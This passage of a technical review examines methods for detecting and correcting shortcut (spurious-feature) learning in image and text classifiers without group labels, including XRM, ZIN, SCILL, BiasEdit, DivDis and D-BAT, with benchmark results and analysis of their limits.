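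The minority examples are the 1,500 images whose color does not match the label if shape is the core feature, or the 2,500 images whose shape does not match the label if color is the core feature. A reference model trained on the pooled data makes the same errors in both cases.

XRM did better than standard training when shape was the core feature and worse when color was. In the third row, shape matched the label more often than color did, yet XRM treated color, the easier feature, as the shortcut. XRM therefore assumes that the easier feature is spurious, even if the harder one predicts the label better.

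The scores warrant some caution. Suppose a classifier follows both shape and color when they agree, and follows shape in a share $a$ of the cases where they conflict. It scores $0.10+0.65a$ on the first row's test data and $0.85-0.75a$ on the second row's, so the two scores can't add up to more than 95%. XRM's scores add up to 128%, and standard training's add up to 122%. Something besides the pooled training data must have differed between the runs, perhaps the validation data used to choose settings.

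An earlier experiment on the same pair agrees much better with the limit. *ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) compared methods that use only pooled data with IRM, an invariant learner that is told which environment each image came from.

| Method | Shape is core | Color is core |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
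| IRM with known environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL scored about 53 points higher than standard training in one version and 62 points lower in the other. Only IRM did well in both, because the environment labels show which feature's link to the label varies between environments.

### What extra information is enough?

Lin and colleagues define core features as the direct causes of the label. They prove that, for any pooled distribution of inputs and labels that contains spurious features, a different process could produce exactly the same distribution with at least one of those spurious features as a core feature. More data of the same kind therefore cannot show which process is the real one. Disagreement between models trained on that data cannot show it either, because the models would disagree about the same examples under both processes.

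An additional variable $Z$, such as the time or place at which somebody took each photograph, can settle it. Let $H(Y\mid A)$ be the uncertainty about the label that remains once $A$ is known, and let $\rho$ be a rule that uses $Z$ to sort examples into environments. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, needs two conditions. For the core features $X_v$,

$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every rule }\rho,$$

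and for each spurious feature $X_s$,

$$H(Y\mid X_s)-H(Y\mid X_s,\rho(Z))\geq C>0\quad\text{for some rule }\rho.$$

So $Z$ must add no information about the label beyond what the core features provide, but it must reveal a change in how each shortcut relates to the label. If the two environments of colored digits came from different years, the year would meet both conditions. Color's match rate would change between years in one version, and shape's match rate would change in the other.

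These conditions are sufficient for ZIN to find the core features under some further assumptions, for example that every feature adds some information about the label. Lin and colleagues also prove that ZIN can fail if either condition is violated. Checking the condition on the core features is difficult, because it requires knowing what they are.

The choice of $Z$ matters in practice. On a CelebA task where gender was a shortcut for whether a person is smiling, ZIN's worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one additional attribute, such as whether the person looks young, and 67.3% with seven. Standard training also reached 47.6%, and IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. Location worked better than climate as $Z$ in a test on satellite data. Climate helps determine what grows on the land, so it carries information about the label itself.

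Lin and colleagues also show that the training inputs and labels cannot serve as $Z$, and they count EIIL as a method that uses them this way. If a method can split the training examples arbitrarily, it can put one class in each environment, which makes even a core feature look unstable. A particular error set can still work. For example, XRM's split of the colored digits left shape equally reliable in both parts. But the theorem shows that success isn't guaranteed, so it depends on whether the reference model learned the right thing.

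### Several shortcuts in one error set

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, give two criteria that inferred groups must meet before an invariant learner can use them to remove all shortcuts:

- *Falsity exposure*: no spurious feature, or combination of them, predicts the label equally well in every group.
- *Label balance*: the classes occur in the same proportions in every group.

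Counting the labels in each inferred group shows whether they are balanced. When Chen and colleagues applied EIIL to MultiNLI, one label was 2.87 times as common as another in the first inferred group but only 0.17 times as common in the second. Such an imbalance can make even a core feature's link to the label appear to change between groups. Weighting each example by its class's share of the whole dataset, divided by that class's share of the group, corrects the imbalance.

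Falsity exposure is harder to check, and an error set can violate it if the data contain two shortcuts. Suppose that the background matches the label in 90% of 1,000 images and the object's color matches it in 80%, independently within each class. A reference model that uses both shortcuts will follow the background when the two conflict, because the background matches the label more often.

| Background matches | Color matches | Images | Reference model |
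|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 720 | right |
| yes | no | 180 | right |
| no | yes | 80 | wrong |
| no | no | 20 | wrong |

The error set makes up 10% of the data and contains all 100 exceptions to the background shortcut. It contains only 20 of the 200 exceptions to the color shortcut, also 10%, so its enrichment for them is 1. Color matches the label in 80% of images both inside and outside the error set, so invariant learning does not discourage the model from using color. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever two such shortcuts differ in strength.

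A test of the prediction used digits with two shortcuts, a color and a small patch. Because a quarter of the labels were wrong, the best possible accuracy was about 75%. With settings chosen on ordinary validation data, standard training scored 50.6% on test data where the shortcuts no longer held. IRM scored 50.7% even when given the true split into majority and minority examples, so the problem was the kind of split, not mistakes in inferring it.

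Their own method, SCILL, uses the reference model's probabilities instead of its errors. It sorts examples by predicted probability, splits them until the prediction is only weakly related to the label within each group, and then balances the classes. SCILL with IRM reached 62.5% on the digits. On the HANS sentence pairs it reached 69.1%, compared with 65.4% for EIIL and 64.9% for standard training. Adding class balancing to EIIL gave 63.9%, and removing it from SCILL gave 64.3%, so neither the splitting nor the balancing was enough alone.

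Results are less discouraging on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are shortcuts. Joshi and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 56.8% for standard training, 68.3% for JTT, 78.9% for EIIL and 80.5% for SPARE, compared with 82.7% for balancing the eight true groups. The theory describes a reference model that weighs the shortcuts optimally and an invariant learner that trains on the reference model's errors. But a network early in training may make mistakes when either shortcut fails, and SPARE's clusters can separate images where one shortcut fails from those where both hold. All these methods used group labels for tuning.

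Joshi and colleagues measured the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on five datasets. Averaged over methods, the gap grew from at most 5 points with four groups to nearly 10 with eight and 18 with sixteen. Missing group labels explain only part of this growth, because the gap also grew for the best method that used true groups. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets also differ in other ways.

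A user without group labels will not find the second shortcut by looking through the error set, because its exceptions are no more common there than elsewhere. Training a corrected model and examining its new errors is more promising. Once the model stops using the background, it may rely more on color, in which case its errors will include the color exceptions. But the user cannot tell from the training data when to stop, and another round after the last shortcut is gone would flag the exceptions to the core feature.

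### No minority examples to find

If the shortcut holds in every training example, there are no minority examples to flag. In the earlier Bayes formula, setting $r=1$ makes the minority share of the errors zero, however often the model departs from the shortcut. Any errors are on difficult or mislabelled majority examples.

In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) trained models with several methods on such data. The table shows accuracy on test images that break the shortcut and on those that follow it. The faces are the young and old ones from earlier sections, with gender as the shortcut. BE is a later refinement of Learning from Failure.

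| Method | Faces, break | Faces, follow | Waterbirds, break | Waterbirds, follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 38.0% | 99.3% | 21.7% | 95.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 39.5% | 97.9% | 39.9% | 83.5% |
| Learning from Failure with BE | 34.2% | 90.5% | 63.1% | 48.4% |
| BiasEdit | 62.5% | 98.9% | 58.3% | 91.5% |

BE scores 63.1% on the Waterbirds exceptions, where random guessing would score 50%, but its accuracy on the other images fell by almost half, and the average of the two is lower than for standard training. Some earlier papers chose the checkpoint by test accuracy on the exceptions, which makes such results look better. With that choice, Learning from Failure's accuracy on the Waterbirds exceptions rises from 39.9% to 71.6%.

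BiasEdit creates the missing examples. A vision-language model lists keywords for each image, and the method picks the keyword most informative about each class, excluding the class name. It picked "water" for waterbirds and "forest" for landbirds. An image editor then changes that attribute, or changes the class while keeping the attribute. The statistics can't show that "water" is spurious, since a keyword for a real feature of the bird, such as "webbed feet", could be just as informative. But a person can read the chosen keyword and judge whether it is spurious without group labels.

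Two other methods, DivDis and the previously mentioned D-BAT, train models to disagree on unlabeled images. Both require the shortcut to fail in some of those images. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) introduced DivDis in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. It trains several final layers, called heads, on shared features. Each head must classify the training data correctly, while a penalty pushes the heads' predictions on the unlabeled images towards statistical independence. DivDis then requests labels for the images, typically 16, on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the most accurate head.

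Lee and colleagues removed both minority groups from the Waterbirds training data and used the validation images, whose backgrounds are balanced, as unlabeled data. Worst-group accuracy was 7.0% for standard training, 26.5% for JTT and 82.4% for DivDis. A second table lists the same JTT figures under a CelebA task, so one entry is probably a copying error. An ordinary ensemble of two independently trained networks reached 34.8%. Choosing the better network with the same kind of label request that DivDis uses raised this only to 36.0%, so the two had apparently learned much the same rule.

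DivDis had more trouble when four features all matched the label perfectly. Each input combined a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object. With four heads, the best accuracy for each feature was 99.4%, 75.1%, 66.1% and 53.4%, the last barely above the 50% expected by chance. On the chest X-rays with drains, DivDis improved the ranking of patients without a drain only slightly, from 0.717 to 0.737 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even that test used unlabeled images with equal numbers of patients with and without drains, so somebody had to know about the drains.

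D-BAT, by Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains its models one after another. The first learns in the standard way. The second must fit the same training data while minimizing, on each unlabeled image,

$$-\ln\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' probabilities for classes 0 and 1. If the first model gives class 1 a probability of 0.9, this penalty is 1.71 when the second model does the same and 0.20 when it gives 0.1.

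On digits joined to photographs of cars or trucks, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3% when the unlabeled images came from the test distribution, but only to 58.0% when they showed other objects, such as frogs and cats. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that the second model may learn to distinguish the unlabeled images from the training images and change its answers only on the unlabeled ones. It would then disagree as required without learning a new feature.

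Whether DivDis or D-BAT works better depends on how often the shortcut holds in the unlabeled data. If it holds in half of 1,000 images, a bird classifier and a background classifier disagree on the other 500. This suits DivDis, which trains classifiers to make statistically independent predictions, but not D-BAT, which trains them to disagree on all 1,000. If the shortcut fails in every image, the two classifiers disagree on all 1,000, which suits D-BAT but not DivDis.

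*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this pattern. Each method lost up to 30 points away from its best proportion, and both fall to chance if the shortcut always holds in the unlabeled data too. The second-best choice of network and pretraining scored up to 20 points lower than the best. Using more than two models brought no meaningful improvement.

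A user cannot recognize a perfect shortcut from the labeled data alone, because a good model on good data would also have high accuracy on held-out images and almost no errors. Strong disagreement between DivDis heads on new, unlabeled images is a useful warning, and a few class labels can then show which head is right. Agreement is only weak evidence that there is no shortcut, because the unlabeled images may contain the same one.

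### A reference model that does not rely on the shortcut

Even when the training data contains minority examples, errors and disagreement can miss them if the reference model has learned the core feature. Lin and colleagues generated data with one core and one spurious feature. The spurious feature matched the label in 99.9% of cases in the first half of a time period and less often in the second half. The table shows how often each feature matched the label on average, and the worst accuracy across four test environments.

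| Shortcut matches | Core feature matches | Standard training | EIIL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 57.3% | 16.8% | −40.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | +4.7 |
| 85% | 80% | 25.8% | 49.2% | +23.3 |
| 95% | 90% | 23.4% | 53.8% | +30.4 |
| 90% | 80% | 15.1% | 56.4% | +41.3 |
| 95% | 80% | 7.6% | 59.4% | +51.8 |

Lin and colleagues suspect that EIIL's reference model sometimes learned both features. The results support this, since EIIL helped most where the shortcut was a much better predictor than the core feature, and did serious harm where the core feature was better. When the core feature is better, the reference model's errors are mostly examples on which that feature fails, so the next stage learns to rely on it less.

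The problem can also be partial. When the shortcut in Joshi and colleagues' images was learned slowly, the inference methods assigned a larger share of minority examples to the majority, because the early network already used some core features. On CivilComments, the early model relies less on the shortcut than the fully trained model does.

Time stamps could reveal this failure without group labels. In the first row of the table, the shortcut's match rate falls from 99.9% to 70%, so the error rate of a model that follows the shortcut would rise from about 0.1% to 30%. A model that follows the core feature would stay near 10%. A reference model whose accuracy is stable across dates, hospitals or cameras is a poor detector of any shortcut that varies between them. If the shortcut is equally common everywhere, however, stable accuracy doesn't show whether the model follows it.

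### Groups that are hard for other reasons

A group can have low accuracy because its examples are blurred, ambiguous or complicated. Suppose 500 of 10,000 bird photographs are too dark to show much of the bird, and a model gets 40% of these wrong and 2% of the others. Its error set contains 200 dark images and 190 others, which gives a precision of 51% and an enrichment of about 10. Many sets flagged when a model relies on a real shortcut do no better. The worst group can be identified from the errors here, but training on the dark images more often does not restore the missing detail, and a large network may simply memorize them.

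If the official groups are defined by background, most of the same 200 images count as false alarms. Disagreement may miss them entirely, because two models that both give a dark image a probability near 0.5 hardly differ.

Sometimes even correct group labels do not improve worst-group accuracy. On ImagenetBG, a benchmark that tests object recognition on changed backgrounds, Pezeshki and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 78.4% for standard training. Group DRO reached 78.2% with either human group labels or XRM's. Giving more weight to either set of groups therefore does not remove whatever limits the worst group on this benchmark.

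People can separate some of these causes by classifying a sample of flagged images without seeing the recorded labels. If they can't tell what an image shows, information is missing. If they agree with one another but not with the recorded label, the label is probably wrong. If they find the image easy and agree with the recorded label, the model either follows a shortcut or has not learned a feature that people use. Adding labeled images of the same kind helps in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. To tell them apart, researchers need to change the suspected shortcut, for instance by replacing the background, and check whether the prediction changes.
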